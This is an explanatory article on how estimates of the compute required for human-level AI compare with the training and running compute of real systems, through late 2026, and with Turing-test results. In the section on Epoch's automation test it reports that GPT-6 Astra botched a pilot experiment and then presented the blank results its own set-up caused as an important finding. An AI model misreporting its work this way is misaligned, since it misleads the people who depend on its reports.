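# How well past estimates of the compute needed for human-level AI have held up

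## What a compute estimate claims and how it can be scored

A compute estimate for human-level AI is a figure for how much calculation a machine must do to match the human mind. Researchers have offered such figures since 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing guessed how much storage a machine would need to pass for a person in a short typed conversation. Later researchers mostly counted the brain's neurons or synapses, or studied one well-understood part such as the retina, and converted the result into computer operations. Many then turned the figure into a date by working out when a computer that powerful would be cheap enough to use for AI.

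### Units

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point, such as multiplying 19.99 by 1.2. The European Union's AI Act defines it as any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

FLOP measures the amount of computation done, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a machine does it. The difference is like that between kilometres and kilometres per hour. Sony's PlayStation 5 reaches 10.3 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10¹³ (PlayStation Blog, 2020), so an hour of play at full speed takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The notation is easy to misread because the last letter of "TFLOPS" on Sony's specification sheet stands for "per second", while much AI writing uses "FLOPs" as a plural.

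Older estimates are in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a program, which may do arithmetic or just move a number. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec put the original 1984 Macintosh at half a MIPS and a person's general ability to calculate at under a millionth of a MIPS (less than one instruction per second). Treating an instruction as about one FLOP is crude, but the error is small compared with the differences between estimates.

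Those gaps are so wide that people measure them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A million seconds (under twelve days) and a billion seconds (about 32 years) differ by three orders of magnitude. One second and 32,000 years differ by twelve orders of magnitude.

### Training compute and running compute

A modern AI system is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A lab sets them by training the system, which means running the program on a huge number of examples and adjusting the parameters slightly along the way. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes. Running compute, or inference compute, is the FLOP/s the finished system needs while it works.

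Training a program takes far more compute than running it once, because training means running it over and over. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition program. The program needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image, while training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much.

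For larger systems, the gap between the compute needed to run a system and the compute needed to train it can be far wider. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) considered a single model that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She guessed that running it would take about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second's worth of human experience, and that training it would take 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how much experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback. Mistaking the running figure for the training compute would therefore understate the training compute by 15 to 22 orders of magnitude. A computer working at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would need about 32 million years to perform even 10³¹ FLOP.

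The early estimates were mostly of running compute, which made sense while programmers wrote most AI programs by hand. But Moravec distinguished it from training compute. In 1998 he pictured factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, doing the training once so that the maker could copy the result into every robot. That figure compares only the machines' speeds, and the total training compute also depends on how long the factory machine runs. Moravec's figure for the brain was 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. A year of training at 1,000 times that rate comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly three million times less than the low end of Cotra's range.

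Running compute can still be large when millions of people use a system. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* roughly estimates it for a time when OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers then trained language models on something like 10 trillion tokens, and each token takes about three times as much compute in training as in use, so a year of running took close to the same compute as training. But that total covers all users, and a single copy still needs less compute to run than the model took to train.

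### From a requirement to a date

A compute-based forecast combines a requirement, the amount of compute that is supposed to be enough for human-level AI, with a supply curve, the amount a project can afford each year given hardware prices and its budget. The forecast date is the year in which the curve reaches the requirement. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, splits Cotra's model in this way. It finds the supply side relatively straightforward because there are trends to extend, but says that estimating the requirement raises many difficult questions.

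An example with invented round numbers shows how the parts interact. Suppose human-level AI requires 10³⁰ FLOP of training. In 2020, a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest project spends $10 million, so it gets 10²⁴ FLOP, six orders of magnitude short. Suppose also that the compute a dollar buys grows tenfold every ten years and that budgets grow tenfold every five. The largest project's compute then grows by three orders of magnitude per decade, one from falling prices and two from growing budgets, so the gap closes in 20 years and the forecast is 2040.

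| Change to the toy forecast | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Requirement twice as large | 2041 |
| Requirement 1,000 times as large | 2050 |
| Three orders of magnitude take 20 years instead of 10 | 2060 |
| Three orders of magnitude take 5 years instead of 10 | 2030 |

Changing the compute requirement by a factor of two moves the date by one year. Changing the growth rate by a factor of two moves it ten years earlier or twenty years later, because growth compounds. An error in the growth rate therefore matters far more than a proportionally equal error in the requirement, but errors in the requirement can be much larger. Cotra considered several candidate requirements, whose medians range from about 10²⁸ to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's summary. At the toy growth rate, that difference of 13 orders of magnitude moves the date by 43 years.

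The toy forecast also leaves out a source of supply. Researchers keep finding better algorithms and better training data, so that a model reaches the same performance with less compute. The usual name for this is algorithmic progress, though an article in Epoch AI's newsletter prefers "software progress", since much of the gain may come from the data. Forecasters include it by counting in effective compute:

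$$\text{effective compute} = \text{training compute} \times G$$

$$G = g^{\,t}$$

Here *g* is the factor by which methods improve each year, and *t* is the number of years since a reference year. If *g* is 2, the methods of 2030 are 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as efficient as those of 2020. The toy project can afford 10²⁷ FLOP by 2030, which makes 10³⁰ FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms. That meets the requirement, so the date moves from 2040 to 2030 although the requirement, the hardware prices and the budgets are all as before. The newsletter article has a best guess for *g* of about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and across that interval the toy date runs from 2030 back to 2023. (The formula assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally, which may well be false.)

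A training requirement in FLOP therefore needs a year attached to it. Cotra's is for 2020, since she asked how much compute training would take with that year's architectures and algorithms.

A forecast can also have the right requirement and the wrong date. Cotra's median date was around 2050, and the newsletter article reports the view that this may be over a decade too late because she underestimated algorithmic progress. That criticism concerns supply, so her requirement could still be sound. Errors in the requirement and in growth can also cancel out. A forecaster who set the toy requirement 1,000 times too high and growth 50% too fast would still arrive at 2040.

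Moravec kept roughly the same forecast date after revising the numbers behind it. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the mid-1980s he thought the brain was equivalent to 10 trillion operations per second and expected a 10,000-dollar computer to reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the requirement tenfold and lowered the price of the computer to 1,000 dollars. The new target required a hundred times more computing per dollar, but his date was still about 2030 because computing costs had begun to fall faster.

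### What a success or a failure refutes

An estimate of the compute needed for human-level AI is harder to score than a prediction of when it will arrive. A predicted date is easy to check once that year comes, but nobody can look up the true compute requirement, and the evidence comes from whatever systems people happen to have built.

If a system meets a performance bar with compute C, any claim that the bar needs more than C is false. A system that fails with the same compute refutes only the claim that C is enough with present methods, since someone may yet write a better program for the same machine.

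The computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS for some 35 years, by Moravec's account, and nothing like human-level AI ran on them. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, held that existing computers were already powerful enough and that AI was missing a few theoretical breakthroughs. The lack of success showed only that 1 MIPS was not enough for the programs people then knew how to write, so it did not prove McCarthy wrong.

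A machine that meets a compute estimate may also fail to match the brain for reasons other than arithmetic speed. Carlsmith's estimates assume that the machine has all the memory and internal communication it can use. The PlayStation 5 performs about 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of the range he finds plausible for the brain (10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s), but it has 16 gigabytes of memory, and Moravec estimated that the brain has about 6,000 times as much. Failing to make the console think like a person would therefore not necessarily show that the FLOP/s estimate is wrong.

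Overestimates are easier to expose than underestimates. One success with less compute refutes an estimate that was too high, but an estimate that was too low can survive any number of failures, because its defender can always say that the right software hasn't been written yet. Carlsmith found the same asymmetry when making his estimates, since it was easier to show that an amount of compute is enough than that it is strictly required. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at less than 10%. No failed system could refute the first judgement outright, though repeated failures with ample compute should gradually lower confidence that the right software is within reach. A count of exposed errors will therefore tend to include more overestimates, even if researchers guess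 too low just as often.

Scoring an estimate also depends on which methods it assumes. Suppose someone estimated that a task needs 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods. If methods became a thousand times more efficient by 2030, a system that does the task that year after 10²⁷ FLOP of training does not refute the estimate, because the effective compute is the same.

Some estimates are upper bounds rather than best guesses. Cotra argued that by the time a project can afford her brute-force route to AI, somebody will plausibly have taken that route or a cheaper one. Holden Karnofsky relied on this reading of her model in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while granting that the model leaves out obvious obstacles such as the difficulty of setting up training for some tasks. If human-level AI takes less compute than an upper bound, the bound was higher than it needed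 to be, but it was not wrong.

A project that uses the full amount of compute and fails would be evidence against an estimate meant as a ceiling. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of forecasts from biology, expected roughly that outcome. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky objects that nobody really knows that a given amount of compute will produce a given result. Yudkowsky also suspected that the language models of the day would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. Karnofsky answered that something not too far from those models would probably be enough, given decades of further innovation. They disagree about whether the estimate is a ceiling at all, and a success with less compute would settle that in Karnofsky's favour.

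### Four bars

A compute estimate can't be scored until someone specifies what the system has to do. "Human-level" usually means matching people across most cognitive work, but researchers have used the term for quite different targets, most of which fall under four definitions.

- **A five-minute imitation game.** In Turing's test a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which.
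- **Expert results in narrow intellectual fields.** One of Carlsmith's sample tasks belongs here: a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, within six hours.
- **Most paid remote work.** This means the jobs people do through a computer, including long projects with vague instructions.
- **All cognitive work.** Carlsmith's own question concerns the whole set of cognitive tasks that a human brain can perform, from writing software to reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature*.

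If a system passes the imitation game with less compute than an estimate said was necessary, that estimate was too high, but the result doesn't test an estimate for remote work. Cotra's target is harder to score this way because she defined it by AI's effect on the world. AI could match the impact of the Industrial Revolution by doing most remote work, even if it still failed at some cognitive tasks.

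## How much compute capable AI systems have used

Checking an estimate requires knowing how much compute real systems used. AI labs usually keep their models' training compute secret to avoid helping competitors, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most available figures are therefore outsiders' estimates, made with one of two methods.

### Estimating training compute from outside

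One method counts the arithmetic. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Each parameter then costs about two FLOP per token, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. During training the computer also works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which costs about four FLOP more. That makes six in total:

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

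The other method counts the hardware:

$$\text{training compute} \approx \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP/s per chip} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a good test because Meta published the inputs to both formulas. The model is dense, with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, as its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports. The first method gives

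$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

For the second, Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, roughly what 16,000 chips do in 80 days. That is 1.1 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of just under 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and Meta's utilisation was around 40%, so

$$(1.1 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \approx 4.4 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

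The two answers differ by about 15%, which is close enough for this purpose.

Training compute is harder to estimate for newer models. Many are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, so the first formula needs the number of active parameters, not the total. Training also now has more than one stage. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes second, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief scientist, explains that this second stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The model writes out a great many attempts during this stage, and an estimate based only on the pretraining data leaves out the compute they use.

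Number formats also add some ambiguity. Recent chips do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A FLOP count alone doesn't show which format the developer used, so two estimates for the same run can differ by a factor of two.

Outsiders often have none of the figures needed to calculate a closed model's training compute. They may know roughly how many chips the company owns, or guess the model's size from its price and speed. Economics also limits the length of a training run. Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but that runs longer than about nine months are probably a waste, because a lab that starts later can use better chips and methods.

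### The training runs behind well-known models

GPT-3 has the most reliable compute figure of the early large language models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP by the first formula. OpenAI has not published the corresponding numbers for its later flagship models. The figures below for the Grok models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are Epoch AI's estimates. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10²⁶ FLOP (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025).

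| System | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Source | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | Brown and colleagues | High |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Outside estimates | Medium |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | Meta | High |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Above 10²⁶ | Epoch AI | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Above 10²⁶ | Outside estimates | Low |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI | Medium |
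| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ | Outside estimates | Low |

Grok 4, released five years after GPT-3, took about 1,600 times as much compute to train. But the compute figures in the table don't rise steadily. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 yet seems to have taken no more than half the compute, probably because OpenAI got more out of extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than out of a bigger pretraining run. After 2025, it is no longer safe to assume that a newer or better model is larger.

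In mid-2026, a year after Grok 4 came out, Epoch AI's online summary of its findings still listed it as the largest known training run. According to the same summary, training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: fourfold to sixfold). If the largest known run had grown at that rate, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. Either some lab has done a run of that size without disclosing it, or the largest runs have stopped growing so fast.

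### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate how much compute went into the company's Claude models. He said that most of those released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. No other leading lab has given such a figure for its 2026 models, so it matters exactly what this one covers.

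McCandlish's claim is about "Most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that he said pushed the frontier of capabilities. According to *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish said in a follow-up that the claim covers reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pretraining. So the low figure doesn't come from leaving out that later training.

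"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and those may be the models that matter most here. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates training compute, replied to backslashN that the wording is consistent with more than 10²⁶ FLOP for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, and probably for Opus 5.5. The writer Benjamin Todd had already suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the first Mythos model's leap in ability might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

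The 10²⁶ figure is also limited to released models, so it doesn't apply to three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. Anthropic published results for them on the day of McCandlish's statement. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, on Anthropic's overall measure of ability, according to another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

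A model's own training compute can also understate the compute needed to build it from scratch. Nesov thinks one of the Opus models may have been trained partly on the outputs of a larger Mythos model, a technique called distillation. If so, the compute that produced the Mythos model also contributed to the Opus model, but a count of the Opus model's own training would leave it out.

The disclosure shows how far off a careful outside estimate can be. Nesov had guessed that Opus 4.x, the generation Anthropic sold in early 2026, had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them. That makes 78 trillion tokens, and the first formula then gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He had arrived at the size partly by asking what would leave Anthropic a plausible profit at the price it charged. After McCandlish's statement he lowered his guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens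 for each, or 27 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The new figure is a quarter of the old one. (It isn't independent support for McCandlish, since Nesov chose it to fit what McCandlish had said.)

Epoch AI's forecast from 2025 may have been too high for a similar reason. Epoch AI extended past trends and projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. If most of the year's models from one leading lab fell below that threshold, a count closer to the conservative 10 seems more likely.

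OpenAI's and Google's models may have taken more compute to train than Anthropic's. According to IT之家, McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures. McCandlish was also arguing for Anthropic's position that regulation should start at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold the company had earlier backed in California, because a rule set at 10²⁶ would not cover some highly capable models. The lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models, so the company has little to gain from understating its compute to promote that policy.

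Anthropic could certainly have used far more compute. Its New Carlisle site, which it shares with Amazon, is the largest known AI data centre and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips by Epoch AI's count. At 40% utilisation, the whole site would deliver 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days. In nine months it could complete nearly 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is a fair guess at the most compute any lab could have put into one model by the end of 2026 without combining several sites.

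For comparison with past estimates, 10²⁶ FLOP is a reasonable figure for a leading model of 2026, and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest known run. A secret run could be about ten times larger than that, but could hardly be a thousand times larger.

### Running compute

A finished model only has to do the first part of the work, the two FLOP per active parameter:

$$\text{running compute} \approx 2 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{tokens per second}$$

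The compute needed to run a model is easy to work out if the model is open-weight, meaning anybody can download its parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one such model, the reasoning model R1, in January 2025. R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, so each token takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. At 50 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read, one copy needs 3.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is about a third of the peak speed of a PlayStation 5 and below the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. The console still couldn't run R1, because its memory would hold only a small fraction of the parameters.

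The formula slightly underestimates the compute used in long conversations because it omits the computation needed to refer back to earlier text. The best closed models are also probably larger than R1. If Nesov's revised guess that Opus 4.x models have 450 billion active parameters is right, one writing at the same speed needs 4.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, twelve times as much as R1.

These are rates for one copy producing one stream of text, and hard tasks take many more tokens than easy ones. A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers, and each token of working costs as much as a token of the answer. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, may go on for hours. Developers can also set many agents to work on the same problem. With R1's cost per token and some invented but realistic token counts, the totals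 are:

| Task | Tokens | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A short answer | 300 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| An answer after long reasoning | 30,000 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| One agent on a long task | 1 million | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1,000 such agents | 1 billion | 7 × 10¹⁹ |

The last total is more than three million times the first, with the same trained model throughout, but it is still tiny compared with a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The expense is noticeable but not prohibitive. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*), so a billion tokens would cost $40,000.

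Letting a model reason for longer usually improves its results, so training compute alone doesn't determine what it can do. A lab can get some extra ability either by training a bigger model or by letting the existing one work longer. This complicates any comparison with an estimate of running compute. If one copy of a model does a person's job, its FLOP/s are the right figure to compare with an estimate for one brain. If the job takes a thousand copies, they should all count, though the fair human comparison might then be a large team.

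Figures for the compute used to run AI systems also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips account for only part of that fall. Much of the rest comes from smaller models that can do the same work.

### What the systems of December 2026 can do

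Language models have already passed the lowest of the four bars, the five-minute imitation game.

The strongest evidence on the second bar, expert results in narrow intellectual fields, comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. The conjecture had been one of the main open problems in theoretical computer science. Its truth means that for many optimisation problems even slightly better approximate answers are out of practical reach, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November AI was used in proving the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 has also solved two open problems in theoretical physics. All of these results are far harder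 to achieve than Carlsmith's sample task, a perfect Putnam score.

AI models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. The evaluation group METR charts AI's task time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. On the earlier version of the chart, that length doubled about every four months. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

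Reinforcement learning probably explains much of this unevenness. It works best when a computer can score millions of attempts, as it can with proofs or programs but not with choices of research direction. Whether AI has cleared the second bar therefore depends heavily on the field. It has in mathematics, so estimates of the compute needed for expert mathematics can now be checked, but those for expert philosophy can't be yet.

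The third bar is the ability to do most paid remote work. The Remote Labor Index tests this directly with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. People judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a human professional delivered. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. When Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a success rate of 41.3% for that model at high effort, and about 21% each for Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz thinks this gain alone establishes that Fable 5.2 can handle tasks that were impossible before.

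In about a year, the best public model has gone from doing at least as well as the professional on almost no projects to doing so on two in five, but it still falls short on the rest. Nesov expects Fable to be above 10²⁶ FLOP, so the 41.3% is not good evidence of what AI can do with less compute than that.

Models looked less capable when Epoch AI tested them on its own work. Its staff gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their jobs, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The staff scored the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

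A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job. The models may have earned their points on the easier requirements, and the work on every task would have been sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those blanks as an important finding about what the models could do, although its own set-up had caused them.

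In November, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the staff repeated the exercise with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard. Those two models top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Fable 5.2's score of 174 was a record and above the earlier trend (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

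The Epoch test is small, and it is stricter than it looks because the staff had dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try. They now partly automate that step in their daily work. A test that removes each task once AI can do it will always show AI failing. The remaining tasks are still ordinary work at a small research organisation, and the failures were mostly in judgement and in picking up unstated conventions, which matter in many jobs. The Remote Labor Index probably tests these things less, because a freelance project arrives with a written brief and ends with one deliverable.

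On this evidence, AI can do a substantial minority of remote work to a professional standard, but the third bar requires most of it. The fourth bar, all cognitive work, includes everything in the third and is further off. Known training runs, which have used up to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, haven't been enough to reach either bar with the methods of 2026. No working system has yet disproved estimates above that figure for either bar.

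## Turing and McCarthy on the computers of their day

The lowest estimates came from Turing and McCarthy, who thought the hardware of their day was nearly good enough and the main thing missing was the program. In 1950 Turing guessed that a machine with about 125 megabytes of storage, running no faster than existing computers, could pass for a person in a short conversation. McCarthy thought the computers of the 1970s were fast enough for human-level AI.

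### Turing's estimate

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In most modern versions, the interrogator tries to work out which of two hidden players is human.

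Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and Turing leaned towards the low end. He thought only a very small fraction of it was used for higher kinds of thinking, since most of it probably held visual impressions. He therefore said he would be surprised if the imitation game took more than 10⁹ bits, at least with a blind man as the human player.

Turing's guess of 10⁹ bits was half his figure for the 11th edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 2 × 10⁹ bits. The computer he used at Manchester held about 165,000 bits, about one 6,000th of his guess, but he thought 10⁷ bits was already practicable.

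Turing chose the figure of 10⁹ by judgement, without counting what a conversation requires. His figure for the brain had been at the low end for some time. According to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, he put it at about 10¹⁰ bits in a 1947 lecture and suggested that a few million would be enough for a limited show of intelligence, such as playing chess.

On speed he was bolder. He thought the machines probably didn't need to be any faster, because the parts that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He called this a "margin of safety". But a brain has tens of billions of nerve cells working at once, and the Manchester computer carried out one instruction at a time, very roughly a thousand a second. In a five-minute game it would get through about 300,000 instructions. (Turing did call it one of the slower modern machines.)

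### Why programming looked like the obstacle

Turing had a theoretical reason for seeing programming as the remaining problem. A digital computer with enough storage and speed, and the right program, can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. He thought computers were already fast enough and expected engineers to provide the storage.

He also had a practical reason, which was how slowly he wrote programs himself. He produced about a thousand digits a day, and at that rate sixty people would take fifty years to fill the store:

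$$60 \times 50 \times 365 \times 1{,}000 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{9} \text{ digits}$$

Turing's estimate of the programming work assumed that the programmers never threw anything away. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would be simple, and then educating it. The teacher would use rewards and punishments, along with instructions in some language. The experimenter would try one child program after another and keep the better ones. Turing had already taught one such machine "a few things", though he didn't count the experiment as a real success.

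Turing's proposal is recognisably machine learning, but he gave no figure for training compute. He assumed only that the education would take about as much work as a human child's, meaning work by teachers rather than computation. With today's methods, the education is the computationally demanding part. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take about 10¹⁵ years at a thousand operations a second.

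### Scoring the forecast

Turing predicted that in about fifty years, around 2000, computers with a storage of about 10⁹ would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. To meet that standard, a machine must fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time. As Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?*, the 70% figure is part of this prediction, not Turing's criterion for the game. The criterion is stricter, because it requires the machine to do as well as the man did.

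In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, ran the most direct test. Nearly 300 people, some students and the rest recruited online, played about a thousand games. In each game, an interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which was human. In some games, a prompt told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

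| System | Chosen as the human | Interrogator correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

The top four rows all satisfy Turing's forecast. When the models used the persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual person, and they couldn't reliably tell Llama from a person. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans*, nobody had previously found models passing as often as people in Turing's own set-up.

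ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, came within seven points of Turing's 30%, which shows how low that bar is. In 2014 organisers at the University of Reading announced that another scripted chatbot, Eugene Goostman, had fooled 10 of 30 judges in five-minute chats. That is 33%, just above Turing's figure, and two fewer mistaken judges would have put it below. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused many bad answers, so few researchers accept the result.

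Language models have also done well in later, longer tests. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party game in Finnish with no time limit. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because there is much less Finnish than English to train on. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count. Judges did worst when they relied on style, since many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Segersven and Henttonen also note that some other versions of the test have had different results.

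Wellyanto and colleagues tried something harder, having a system impersonate one of them to that author's friends and colleagues. The judges picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds (65%). Twenty rounds are too few to distinguish this result from guessing, but it is remarkable that it was even close to chance.

The forecast came true about 25 years late if Jones and Bergen's test is the first that counts. An earlier experiment by Jannai and colleagues came close to meeting it. Wellyanto and colleagues report that in its more than 1.5 million two-minute chats, players facing a bot identified it correctly only 60% of the time. But the forecast was for five minutes of questioning, and each player had only one partner to judge.

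Turing was about right on when the storage would arrive. By 2000 an ordinary new PC had around 10⁹ bits of working memory and a far larger hard disk, but no program of the time could use it to pass his test. Either programming was even harder than he thought or 10⁹ bits was too few, and we can't tell which from the delay alone.

### How much storage the passing models used

Neither OpenAI nor anyone else has published the size of GPT-4.5 or ChatGPT 5.2. That makes Llama 3.1 405B the smallest language model of known size to have passed in these tests. Meta released its parameters as 16-bit numbers, so they take up

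$$(4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times 16 \approx 6.5 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}$$

$$\frac{6.5 \times 10^{12}}{10^{9}} = 6{,}500$$

Llama is therefore 6,500 times the size Turing suggested, a little under four orders of magnitude. Storing each parameter in 4 bits, which usually reduces a model's ability only slightly, would lower the ratio to about 1,600. Either way, the model is well within his range for the whole brain.

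This doesn't refute Turing's figure of 10⁹ bits. Llama's parameters also store several languages, computer code and much specialist knowledge, which aren't needed to pass for an introverted young person for five minutes. Small models keep catching up with older large ones, so a repeat of the experiment in 2026 would probably find a much smaller model that passes. But 10⁹ bits is still a long way off. It holds about 62 million parameters at 16 bits each, half as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. That version writes grammatical sentences but soon becomes incoherent.

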